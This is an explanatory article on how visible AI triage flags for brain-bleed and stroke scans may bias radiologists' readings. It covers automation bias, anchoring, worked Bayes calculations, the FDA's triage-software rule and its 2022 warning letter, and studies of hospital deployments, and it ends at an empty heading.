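# How visible AI triage flags affect the radiologist's reading

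## What a triage flag is and how it could change a reading

Radiology triage software analyses medical scans as they arrive and picks out those that may show an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Radiologists interpret scans and write the reports that other doctors act on. In a busy hospital, scans wait in a queue called the worklist, and a scan not marked as urgent can wait for hours. When the software classifies a scan as suspicious, the radiologist may see a triage flag, which can be a mark, a pop-up message or a change in the scan's place in the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears these products as computer-aided triage and notification software (CADt), a class for prioritising scans, not diagnosing them.

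In principle, the software affects only the order of reading, and the radiologist alone decides what each scan shows. In practice, a radiologist who opens a scan because of a flag knows the software's result before seeing the first image. That knowledge might help, but it might also lead the radiologist to see a bleed that is not there. On a scan without a flag, it might make a real bleed easier to overlook. In *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2023) found 16 studies that met their standards, only three of which had put the software into a working clinical pathway. They listed the long-term effect of such prioritising on radiologists' performance as unknown.

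### Where the radiologist sees the result

A patient who has fallen may need a CT scan of the head, which is a stack of X-ray cross-sections. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) describes a system at the University of Chicago's hospital that forwarded every urgent head CT to software from the company Aidoc. The software received no information about the patient's symptoms, and results came back in under three minutes on average.

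The least conspicuous way to use that result is to move the scan up the list and do nothing else. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes this approach at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. When the algorithm detected a bleed, it changed the scan's priority from "routine" to "stat" (at once). The radiologists did not know about the change, so Agarwal and colleagues count them as effectively blinded. A radiologist who knows that software reorders the list could still guess why a routine outpatient scan has moved to the top.

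A coloured mark or icon beside the patient's name shows the radiologist that the AI has flagged the scan, and a pop-up also names the suspected finding. The US device database entry for a French product, AccessGUDID's *CINA (B826CINA100)*, lists both an icon that marks suspicious scans in the worklist and a small pop-up that gives the patient's name, the scan's accession number and the type of finding, either a hemorrhage or a blocked large artery. Ginat reports that in Chicago a small window flashed on the workstation when a new positive case appeared, and could also sound an alert.

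Many products add a preview image. In the version of Aidoc's software that the FDA (2026) cleared for brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), the pop-up includes a compressed greyscale picture captioned "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". The picture has no arrow or outline, but it can still show the radiologist where to look if the software has chosen which slice to display. The Chicago window displayed selected images with findings, and Ginat considered it convenient that radiologists could consult them during the reading to judge whether an alert was true or false.

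The most explicit display is an overlay, a contour drawn on the scan. *CINA-ICH*, an entry in the Grand Challenge product register, lists a segmentation contour among that software's outputs. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) describes a national practice of remote radiologists who could view CINA's overlays while they interpreted the scan. The reader can then see what the software flagged, and where, while still deciding what the scan shows.

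How much a radiologist sees depends on the hospital as well as the product. Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a hemorrhage tool cleared by the FDA (2025), has no user interface. It returns its finding to another company's worklist program, and the user decides whether to display the detection.

Most scans get no flag, which is harder to interpret than a flag because the software may have found nothing, may not have finished, or may never have received the scan. Still, a radiologist used to getting results within three minutes will probably take the absence of a flag as a negative result.

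### Three ways a reading could go wrong

Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight relative to one's own evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that emphasizes lost effort, with people using the machine's cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The same definition distinguishes two types of error. A radiologist makes an error of commission by accepting a false-positive flag and reporting a bleed on a clean scan, and an error of omission by missing a bleed because the software did not flag it.

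Anchoring is the pull of the first piece of information on the judgement that follows. It has a standard measure, the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, set out for medical software:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the software's figure is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the software's figure has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make such estimates alone and then, after a two-week break, with software. In their statistical model, the software's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when the software's prediction was wrong. Some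 of those reversals might have happened without the software, since people do not give identical estimates two weeks apart.

The radiologist sees the triage flag, which acts as the anchor, before looking at the images. There is no initial judgement to put into the formula, so outside an experiment nobody can say how far the flag moved the reading.

False reassurance is a less careful or less suspicious reading because the software raised no flag. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give a hypothetical but recognisable example: during a busy session, the software marks nothing on a mammogram, and the radiologist quickly signs it off as negative and misses a small tumour. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is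 normal. But *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm* (2023) suggests that a radiologist who sees a negative label on a head CT could instead search specifically for small bleeds, because the algorithm tends to miss them.

Showing that the software caused either kind of error requires a comparison with unaided readings, which are made without any AI output. If the software fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist also misses it, the lack of a flag may have falsely reassured the radiologist, or the bleed may have been so faint that the radiologist would have missed it anyway. False reassurance has produced errors if radiologists find fewer of the bleeds that the software missed than they do when reading the same scans unaided. For errors of commission, the comparison uses clean scans. A false flag has produced errors if radiologists report more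 bleeds on these scans when the flag is present than when they read them unaided.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) shows how alerts can change decisions in a different field. Participants prescribed drugs with an alert system that sometimes failed, and a control condition had no alerts. When the system failed to flag a prescribing error, participants missed 28.7% more of the errors than in the control condition. Without that comparison, the additional misses would have looked like ordinary human oversight. Participants also acted on false alerts.

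### How far a flag should move the reader

A flag is evidence, so a radiologist who becomes more suspicious after seeing one is not necessarily biased. Ignoring good evidence is also a mistake. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much the flag should count, given the prevalence of bleeds among the scans, the software's sensitivity (the share of scans with a bleed that it flags) and its specificity (the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag).

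chance of a bleed after a flag = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Agarwal and colleagues pooled ten studies of software for hemorrhage on CT and arrived at a sensitivity of 0.901 and a specificity of 0.903. Rounding both to 90% makes the sums easy. For every 1,000 scans:

| Prevalence | Bleeds flagged | False-positive flags | Bleeds not flagged | Clean scans not flagged | Chance of a bleed after a flag | Chance of a bleed without a flag |
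|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 2 | 882 | 16% | 0.2% |

The 10% row is close to the prevalence that Agarwal and colleagues took from recent routine practice in the UK. At that prevalence, half of the flags are correct. At 2%, perhaps on a list made up mostly of outpatients with headaches, about five in six flags are false, even though the software is no worse. Del Gaizo and colleagues mention the term "accuracy paradox" for this experience, in which a tool with high measured accuracy seems inaccurate to its users because so many of its alerts are wrong.

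Test results can hide this when the test set contains many bleeds. The FDA's summary for Scaida BrainCT-ICH gives a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7%, close to the round figures above. In the test set, 64% of the scans contained a bleed, so about 93% of flags would be correct. At 10% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 46% of flags would be correct.

Bayes' rule is shorter when written with odds. The odds of a bleed after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the flag's likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so a 10% chance of a bleed, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes even odds. Agarwal and colleagues report a positive likelihood ratio of 26.7, which they derived separately by resampling from their statistical model, but their pooled sensitivity and specificity give about 9.3. At 10%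 prevalence, a ratio of 26.7 would make a flag right 75% of the time, compared with about 51% for a ratio of 9.3. The calculations here use sensitivity and specificity directly.

Even so, 50% is an average over quite different systems. Results varied widely across the ten studies, especially for specificity. Ginat measured a specificity of 96% in the Chicago deployment, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that about 71% of its flags would be correct at 10% prevalence. A radiologist would be right to trust that software's flags more than the table suggests.

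These odds apply before the radiologist looks at the images, which are usually much stronger evidence than the flag. Suppose a careful look finds nothing, and suppose that result is 20 times as likely in a patient without a bleed as in one with a bleed. At 10% prevalence, the clean look lowers the odds of a bleed in a flagged patient from even to 1 in 20, a probability of about 5%. Without the software, the same look would have left a probability of about 0.6%. A well-calibrated radiologist therefore keeps some extra doubt about a flagged scan that seems clean and may reasonably go through it again, but that evidence would not justify reporting a bleed.

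The multiplication assumes that the software and the radiologist make their mistakes independently, which is only partly true. If the radiologist can see what set off the flag, such as a harmless calcification that looks bright like blood, the flag is much weaker evidence of a bleed and the odds of one should drop further.

### Counting the flag twice

Bias can then be defined as giving a flag more or less weight than the evidence warrants, which can be tested, at least in principle. Under this definition, radiologists who disregard a good flag are also misjudging it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, when moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is independent.

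A radiologist can overweight a flag by treating a 50% chance of a bleed as a near-certainty. A subtler error is to count the flag twice. Suppose the scan shows a faint bright streak that, judged on its own, is equally typical of blood and of an artefact. If the flag has brought the odds of a bleed to even, the streak should not change them. But the flag may also change how the streak looks. If the radiologist now sees it as three times as typical of blood as of an artefact, the odds become 3 to 1 and the chance of a bleed 75%. To the radiologist, this feels like agreement between two pieces of evidence, the software's and the scan's, but the flag has partly shaped how the scan was read. Counting the flag twice in full would raise the estimate to 90%. The same error can occur when there is no flag. A reader who already expects a clean scan may dismiss the streak, then take the apparently clean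 scan as confirmation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms a hypothesis before consulting the system, treats the output as one item of evidence and checks any disagreement. A triage flag makes it difficult to form a hypothesis first, because the flag is meant to reach the radiologist before the reading.

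A flag that influences the radiologist's reading can reduce the value of having a second reader. Of 1,000 bleeds, software with 90% sensitivity misses 100. If a radiologist working independently would miss 5% of those, both miss five bleeds. If the absence of a flag makes the radiologist less attentive and the miss rate on these scans rises to 15%, both miss 15, even though neither the software nor the radiologist's skill has changed. The real baseline is probably worse than five, since faint bleeds are hard for both. A radiologist's confirmation of a flag is also weaker evidence if the flag helped to produce it. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same logic when they excluded one study from their pooled figures because its researchers had let the software's output inform the reference standard against which they then measured the software.

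### What different studies can reveal

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a flag is a reader study, in which radiologists read a fixed set of scans under controlled conditions. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 scans of the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart so that memories would fade. Half the scans had at least one false-positive AI finding. Because the readers and scans were the same in both conditions, a consistent difference in the readings probably comes from the software.

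Such a design cannot measure how often the harm occurs in a hospital. Researchers choose the mix of scans, often with far more software errors than normal, and readers may grow wary of a tool that is often wrong. Readers also know that no patient is waiting for the answer. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments with before-and-after comparisons, as sources of hypotheses. That seems a little harsh for a good reader study, which gives strong evidence of cause but weak evidence of how far the result applies in practice.

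Before-and-after studies of deployments involve real patients, real fatigue and a natural mix of scans. In 2025 Kim, Jang and Oh reported that after hemorrhage software was introduced, radiologists got to scans with bleeds sooner and their diagnostic performance did not decline. But several things change together in a deployment. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (2023) describes a hospital where radiologists switched from reading scans in order of arrival to reading them by urgency, and began to receive notifications on their workstations as part of the same change. Comparing the two periods cannot separate the effect of seeing a flag from the effects of the new reading order or of changes in staff and patients.

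Overall accuracy can also hide the effect of the flags. Suppose radiologists find 95% of bleeds before the software is introduced, and afterwards find 98% of flagged bleeds but only 68% of unflagged ones. If the software flags 90% of bleeds, radiologists still find 95% overall. Researchers would see the change only if they separately counted the bleeds that the software missed.

Ginat, like many researchers who study deployments, treated the radiologist's final report as correct. Under this standard, if a false flag leads the radiologist to report a bleed, the flag counts as a success, and if the algorithm and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the scan counts as clean. Arbabshirani and colleagues had a neuroradiologist re-read the 34 scans that their algorithm had flagged and the original radiologists had called clean, without telling the neuroradiologist why. Four probably did show a hemorrhage.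 Because the re-reading covered only flagged scans, it could not find bleeds that both the algorithm and the radiologist had missed.

Researchers can also ask radiologists what they do. Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed 65 of them, but state that survey data cannot establish whether AI changes diagnostic behaviour. A radiologist may not notice looking at unflagged scans a little faster, and may never learn of a bleed missed as a result. Surveys are better at recording what people can observe in themselves, such as irritation with false alarms or worry about being sued for overriding a flag.

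## The US clearance rule and the 2022 warning about stroke software

A company can sell triage software in the US without testing whether its flags change how radiologists interpret scans. The reason goes back to the first product in the class, Viz.ai's stroke tool ContaCT, which sent its alerts to someone other than the radiologist.

### How ContaCT created the class

ContaCT looks for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. Faster treatment is likely to save more brain tissue. Ordinarily a radiologist reads the CT angiogram, a CT scan taken with dye in the arteries, and then phones or pages the specialist who treats the blockage. ContaCT receives a copy of the scan, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If that distance is below a fixed threshold, the software sends an alert to the specialist's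 phone with a link to a compressed preview. The FDA explained when it permitted the product that the alert goes out while the first-line provider is still doing the standard review.

Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a page in a database of device files, reproduces the decision summary in which the FDA considered four outcomes. If the software detects a blockage, the specialist gets involved sooner. If it raises a false alarm, the specialist checks the images, disregards the alert and loses a little time. If it misses a blockage, nobody receives an alert and the radiologist finds the blockage in the usual way. If there is no blockage and no alert, nothing changes. The agency concluded that a miss carries "no risk compared to standard of care".

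Viz.ai supported its application with 300 CT angiograms from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage. The software had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%, measured against the majority opinion of neuroradiologists. For 44 of the blockages it detected, the radiology report recorded when the radiologist notified the specialist. Radiologists did so an average of 59 minutes after the scan, compared with 7 minutes for the software. The company did no reader study because, according to the summary, the device had no diagnostic output other than the notification.

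The reasoning is fairly persuasive for this product. Radiologists' readings cannot be influenced by an alert they never receive. The specialist might act too quickly on a false alarm, but specialists are responsible under the labelling for viewing the uncompressed images before making decisions about care.

### What the rule requires

The FDA permitted ContaCT on 13 February 2018 through its De Novo procedure, a route for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predecessor. The decision created a new device class, so later companies could use the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software*, published on 22 January 2020, added the class to federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080.

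Under the rule, the software notifies "a designated list of clinicians" that time-sensitive images are available. The list is not limited to stroke specialists, so a hospital can include the radiologist who will read the scan. Worklist icons and pop-ups are designed for that radiologist, which means the same person receives the alert and reads the scan. This differs considerably from ContaCT, which sent the alert to someone other than the person reading the scan, so "parallel" described two separate tracks.

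The rule also bars the software from pointing the user to a particular spot in the "original image", so it cannot put an arrow or outline on the scan itself. The wording seems to allow the separate previews that many products show, and in practice some teleradiologists can view overlays too. Hiding the location is not obviously safer. An experiment with chest X-rays, described later, compares readers' errors with and without a box around the suspected finding.

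The software also does not remove cases from the reading queue. A product that let a hospital leave unflagged scans unread would fall outside the class. Finally, the software operates in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default for every case. Someone must therefore still read every scan, but that person may already know about the flag when opening it. The definition does not require hiding the flag from the reader, and such a requirement would be odd because the device's purpose is notification.

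Every product in the class must also meet special controls. The company has to describe its algorithms, including how they affect clinical practice, and test how accurate the algorithms are on their own. It also has to demonstrate "effective triage", and the FDA's example of this is improved time to review. The test set needs enough scans from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different equipment. The labelling must describe the intended patients, users and training, list situations in which the software may fail, and summarise the test results.

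A second order in the Federal Register (2020), issued the same day, sets a different requirement for diagnostic software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer. Its makers must show that the device "improves reader performance". The FDA set the same goal for detection software, which points out possible abnormalities. However, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, a company may be able to use standalone tests or side-by-side comparisons instead of a reader study.

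| | Triage software (892.2080) | Diagnosis software for suspected cancer (892.2060) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | Required | Required |
| Main benefit to demonstrate | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review | Better reader performance |
| Evidence on how readers interpret scans with the software | Not required | Required |
| Instructions on use | Training in "appropriate use protocols" | Description of the intended reading protocol |

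So the text doesn't require companies to test how a flag affects interpretation. Even a study of real radiologists' time to review could record only when they opened each scan, not what they concluded. FDA reviewers might conceivably ask for more, because companies must use an "appropriate measure" of clinical effectiveness, but they accepted ContaCT's application without a reader study.

The agency did foresee that users might rely on triage output for primary interpretation or as an aid to diagnosis. Its 2020 order lists this among the risks of the class, with testing and labelling as controls. This treats the problem as misuse, but a radiologist who follows the label exactly and examines every image can still mistake a faint bright streak for blood because they saw a flag first.

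### The argument behind the rule

The clearance premise is easier to assess when set out in steps:

1. A radiologist reads every scan, whether or not the software has flagged it.
2. The radiologist reads each scan as well as they would have without the software.
3. The software can therefore change when a radiologist reads a scan, but cannot make the interpretation worse.
4. An AI miss therefore costs the patient nothing beyond delay.

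Flagged scans move ahead in the queue, so an unflagged scan can wait longer than it would have without the software. The FDA lists this delay among the risks. Apart from the delay, the conclusion follows if the first two steps are true. The rule ensures the first by keeping every scan in the queue. The second assumes that neither a flag nor its absence makes radiologists read a scan less well, and the rule neither ensures this nor requires anyone to check it.

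A formula can show how much depends on the assumption. Let *s* be the software's sensitivity, *m₀* the share of unflagged blockages that radiologists would miss when reading without the software, and *m₁* the share they miss when they know there is no flag.

extra misses per 1,000 blockages = 1,000 × (1 − *s*) × (*m₁* − *m₀*)

Under the premise, *m₁* is no higher than *m₀*, so there are no extra misses. At ContaCT's measured sensitivity, 122 of every 1,000 blockages would arrive without a flag. If the miss rate on those scans rose by five percentage points, radiologists would miss about six more blockages. A fall of only 0.7 percentage points in the miss rate on the 878 flagged blockages would offset these misses. Triage software might well improve radiologists' accuracy overall, but the rule does not require a company to test whether it does.

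### The letter of April 2022

By 2022, information from real-world use had suggested to the FDA that health care providers might not know what stroke software was for and might not be using it as intended. On 11 April the agency published a letter to providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). The letter was a reminder to users, not an enforcement action against a company. The agency warned that unintended use could lead to misdiagnosis and to injury or death, but it described no individual case and gave no count of incidents.

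It made five recommendations:

- Providers should never use the software as a replacement for interpretation by an imaging physician, because it only flags suspected findings.
- They should recognise that it cannot rule out a blockage, so an unflagged scan may still contain one.
- They should recognise that it can improve workflow when they use it to prioritise scans and not to diagnose.
- They should recognise that it removes no scan from the queue, and that an imaging physician still interprets the unflagged ones.
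- They should know which arteries the company designed and tested the product for, since it may not cover them all.

The second recommendation in effect warns against false reassurance, but it concerns providers generally, including emergency doctors and stroke specialists as well as radiologists. The FDA did not compare readings made with and without flags, and the letter contains no measurement of radiologists' bias. The letter is much stronger evidence that some users misunderstood the software than that flags distort a radiologist's reading.

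The American College of Radiology, the US radiologists' professional association, later described the danger more specifically. According to ACR (2023), the makers' own mobile apps commonly deliver results to clinicians in near real time, with little or no warning that the results are for triage only. A clinician may then mistake the result for a diagnosis before a radiologist has checked it, especially where no expert radiologist is immediately available. The college has an interest in keeping its members involved, but the mechanism is plausible. The clinician in this example acts without the radiologist's reading, so the problem is different from that of a visible worklist flag, which may alter the reading itself.

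### What the hospital data added

On 26 July 2023 the FDA updated the letter, leaving the recommendations unchanged and adding a reference to a study it had funded. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence...* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) had appeared online in May 2023. It covered two FDA-cleared stroke products, one at each of two hospitals. The study retrospectively compared the software's results with the original radiology reports for consecutive "code stroke" CT angiograms, the scans hospitals take when they suspect an acute stroke.

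The results depended heavily on which arteries Kunst and colleagues counted. The largest were the internal carotid artery, which carries blood up into the brain, and M1, the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. The branches just beyond M1 are called M2. The researchers then widened the count to all the proximal segments they assessed, including arteries at the front and back of the brain.

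| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity | 97% and 95.6% | 87.8% and 89.6% |
| Scans in the study | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no software result | 79 | 20 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% and 91.9% | 90.7% and 97.9% |
| Sensitivity with M2 included | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity with all proximal segments included | 59.9% | 59.4% |

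The software at hospital B was presumably ContaCT, because the manufacturer's figures match those in ContaCT's file and, according to Innolitics, Viz.ai had by then renamed the product Viz LVO. It did slightly better than advertised in the largest arteries but missed many more blockages further along. The manufacturer had not specified which segments its figures covered.

A separate hospital study of Viz LVO, *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023), found a similar decline, with detection rates of 100% at the end of the internal carotid artery, 93% in M1 and 49% in M2. The researchers still recommended the software, partly for its high negative predictive value, meaning that most scans without a flag had no blockage. That is legitimate evidence, but a doctor who relies on it to dismiss a possible stroke is doing what the FDA warned against in 2022.

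These figures make the premise more important. At a sensitivity of about 60%, the software fails to flag about 400 of every 1,000 blockages, instead of the 122 implied by ContaCT's file. The same five-point rise in radiologists' miss rate would then cause about 20 extra misses instead of six. Missing results add to the problem because they can look the same as negative ones on a worklist. At hospital A, the software returned no result for 11% of scans.

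No one knows whether any radiologist at either hospital was less careful with unflagged scans. Kunst and colleagues, like Ginat in Chicago, treated the original report as the correct answer. If the software and the radiologist both missed a finding, or the radiologist accepted a false flag, the software would therefore have been counted as correct. Such errors would have made it look more accurate than it was, and they would not have shown up as an effect on the radiologist.

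### The case for relying on the radiologist

A defender of the premise can accept all of these numbers and still argue that software that misses 40% of blockages is harmless if radiologists read every scan properly. Radiologists have a professional duty to examine the whole scan, and they are responsible for the report. The labelling states that a flag is not a diagnosis and describes how users should be trained. The flag also gives radiologists little to copy, since FDA's *Product Classification* limits these products to triage and notification and allows no other information from the image analysis. On this view, a reader study would be expensive, would only confirm that radiologists can read scans, and would make patients with strokes wait longer for useful software.

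The American College of Radiology (ACR) has come close to this position, though in a discussion of detection and diagnosis software. In comments to the FDA, ACR (2026) wanted companies to supply certain products only to sites with device-specific training, where the main users could interpret images without the software. It suggested that if the FDA required such users, studies of reader improvement might become less relevant, and the agency could rely on the algorithm's accuracy alone. Harrison.ai, a software company that would save money on testing if the FDA accepted standalone tests, argues similarly in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that such tests can suffice because clinicians routinely verify AI recommendations.

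This is a good answer to the worry that radiologists will skip unflagged scans or simply copy the flag into their reports. It is a weaker answer to the worry that seeing a flag changes how they read a scan, even if they can read it well alone. Rosbach and colleagues tested pathology experts who were all qualified to estimate tumour cells without help, and some still abandoned correct answers when the software was wrong. Their task was different from looking for a blocked artery, but the result makes it hard to assume that qualified readers are immune. Even careful radiologists cannot correct for an influence they do not notice. Training might help them, but the special controls require companies only to describe the training, not to show that it protects the reading.

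### The rule in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has rejected one serious attempt to loosen the rule. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency received a petition from Harrison.ai on 22 October 2025 to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2025), a company that already had one cleared triage product could have sold others without a new review, provided that it monitored them after release and met conditions on transparency and training. The existing special controls would have stayed in force, so companies would still have had to show the same things about readers.

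The Radiological Society of North America opposed the petition, arguing that radiology AI may fail silently, through missed findings or inappropriate triage instead of an obvious malfunction (RSNA, 2026). The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026, and Al-Faruque (2026) confirms in *This Week at FDA* that the refusal covered triage software.

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the rejected petition had claimed radiologists readily detect changes in these devices that could affect safety. The FDA disagreed, replying that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the reader, the software and the true state of disease agree until the software's output has already led to a misdiagnosis. The agency was discussing changes to devices, with mammography as its main example, and was not ruling on triage flags. Still, its reply fits poorly with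 the confidence in 2018 that the usual reading would catch whatever the software missed.

The wording of 892.2080 in FindLaw's January 2025 copy is the same as in 2020, and CustomsMobile still listed the section in July 2026. Companies still use it. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* records that the agency cleared a triage product from Harrison.ai itself on 3 March 2026, while the petition was pending. In November, Hall (2026) reported the clearance of a2z-Omni-Triage in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*. The product looks for conditions as different as a perforated bowel and a fractured tailbone, and it can raise a false flag for any of the nine. If the specificity for each were 95% and the errors were independent, about 37% of scans with none of the nine findings would still get at least one false flag.

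## Hospitals that hid the flag and hospitals that showed it

The FDA's rule lets each hospital choose whether the radiologist who reads a scan sees its flag. A hospital can use the software's result to reorder the worklist, display the result to the radiologist, or do both. Displaying it is the more obvious way to influence the reading. Researchers who study deployments have mostly measured waiting times, but a hospital's choices also determine how much anyone can learn about the readings from its data.

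### A new order without a label

At Geisinger, radiologists saw the reordered list but no flag. Between 6 January and 24 March 2017, Arbabshirani and colleagues ran their algorithm on 347 head CTs ordered as routine. It upgraded 94 of them to "stat", and radiologists reported a bleed on 60 of those. Agarwal and colleagues also count 26 bleeds that radiologists reported on scans the algorithm had left as routine.

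About one in ten of the 253 scans without an upgrade contained a bleed. False reassurance from the software would have been dangerous here, but the radiologists couldn't see its results. They may still have missed some of the bleeds that the software missed. Any such bleeds would be left out of the count, which relied on the radiologists' own reports.

Hiding the flags meant that radiologists read flagged scans nearly unaided, which a visible deployment does not allow. A neuroradiologist re-read the 34 apparent false positives and found four probable bleeds. If all four were real, radiologists working without the flag missed four of 64 flagged bleeds, or about 6%. The numbers are tiny, but they give a rough idea of how many errors a visible flag might have prevented.

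Arbabshirani and colleagues similarly suggested that showing the results in real time might help radiologists. They also wanted the algorithm to show the location of a suspected bleed, for cases where the radiologist sees nothing. The same display would have shown the readers 30 false flags. Whether the benefit would outweigh the harm depends on how many of the 30 would have become false reports, and a deployment with hidden flags can't show that.

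A flag can also do little to influence many of these readings. Only five of the upgraded scans revealed a new bleed in an outpatient. Most of the other 55 presumably came from patients with known bleeds, and a radiologist who has the earlier scans hardly needs software to suggest a hemorrhage.

### The same algorithm shown in three ways

O'Neill and colleagues followed a busy academic neuroradiology practice from September 2017 to March 2019 as it changed how it displayed results from a single commercial hemorrhage algorithm. At first the results appeared in a pop-up widget on a secondary monitor. The practice then marked flagged scans in the worklist, and finally it used the mark to move those scans up the list. The study prompted a commentary, Bhalla and O'Connor's *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (2021).

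O'Neill and colleagues compared waiting times with earlier records, using queueing theory to adjust for how busy the list was. They found no effect from the widget or from the mark alone. Once the practice reordered the list, flagged scans waited about 12 minutes and unflagged ones about 15. The gains were largest for scans ordered as routine.

While the practice used only the widget or the mark, its radiologists saw the software's results, but patients' scans were not read any faster. With the round figures used earlier (90% sensitivity and specificity, 10% prevalence), every 1,000 scans would have included 90 false flags and ten unflagged bleeds. Any harm those errors did to the readings came without the benefit that justifies triage software.

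The flag may well help radiologists by drawing their attention to a bleed, but that is a benefit to diagnosis, which is outside the purpose of triage software. Radiologists may also have ignored the widget, in which case it did them little harm. That is less plausible for a mark in the worklist, because a radiologist may see it when opening the scan even if it didn't influence which scan they opened next.

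An old computer system can push a hospital towards displaying AI flags without reordering the scans, even if the hospital would not otherwise choose to. *Automated Notification System That Facilitates AI Triage on a Legacy PACS System* (Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia. Many older systems for storing and viewing scans cannot accept an AI result or use it to prioritise, so the department built its own alert. O'Neill and colleagues found no reduction in waiting when flags were displayed without reordering.

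### Why Chicago and Geisinger are hard to compare

The Chicago hospital that Ginat studied in 2020 and 2021 both reordered the list and showed the flag, so it seems a natural contrast with Geisinger. Radiologists in Chicago confirmed about 85% of the software's 1,829 flags, while those at Geisinger, who could not see the flags, confirmed 64%. Agreement was therefore higher where the flags were visible, as we would expect if seeing a flag makes radiologists more likely to report a bleed.

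A better algorithm would produce the same difference. The Chicago software was a commercial product trained on about 50,000 scans. It missed 11.6% of bleeds, compared with 30% at Geisinger, and raised fewer apparent false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues give the Geisinger figure as 7.5%, but that is a share of all scans, not of bleeds. Some of the apparent improvement could still come from the flag's influence on the Chicago reports, because Ginat measured the software against those reports. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

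The Chicago display may also have changed when the reading began. Ginat thought radiologists might look at the preview images, decide that a bleed was small or an alert was false, and put off reading the full scan. A radiologist who does this starts the full reading with two anchors, the flag and their own early judgment of it, which they based on a few images the software selected.

### What LungIMPACT randomised

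None of these hospitals assigned its display or reading order at random, but LungIMPACT, a trial at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, randomised the reading order. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested between July 2023 and December 2024. The software, qXR, looks for 29 kinds of abnormality and returns a marked-up copy of the X-ray.

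Staff could view those marks on every day of the trial. On randomly chosen days, the software also sent a notification to the worklist when it suspected an abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray at once. On the other days, X-rays waited for a report as usual. The readers were radiologists and reporting radiographers (radiographers trained to write reports).

Suppose that seeing the marks changes the rate of some reading error by *d*, that prioritising changes it by *o*, and that the rate would be *b* without either:

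error rate on priority days = *b* + *d* + *o*

error rate on ordinary days = *b* + *d*

difference = *o*

The effect of the display cancels out. If the marks caused readers to miss three more cancers in every hundred, they would do so on both kinds of day, and the comparison would show no difference. The trial was therefore a good test of reading order and no test at all of whether readers should see the marks. (The separation isn't perfect, because the worklist notification on priority days was itself a visible flag. A comparison of reports between the two kinds of day could in principle show what this early notice adds to marks that readers would see anyway.)

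On priority days, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients did not get a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis any sooner. Woznitza and colleagues counted all later CT scans partly to catch harms such as reassurance from a normal AI result. But the count could reveal reassurance only if it differed between priority days and other days, and a normal result was available on both. They also suggest that their result makes it less likely that using AI makes a meaningful difference. This doesn't follow, because the trial had no group of readers without AI.

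### Disagreement under a visible mark

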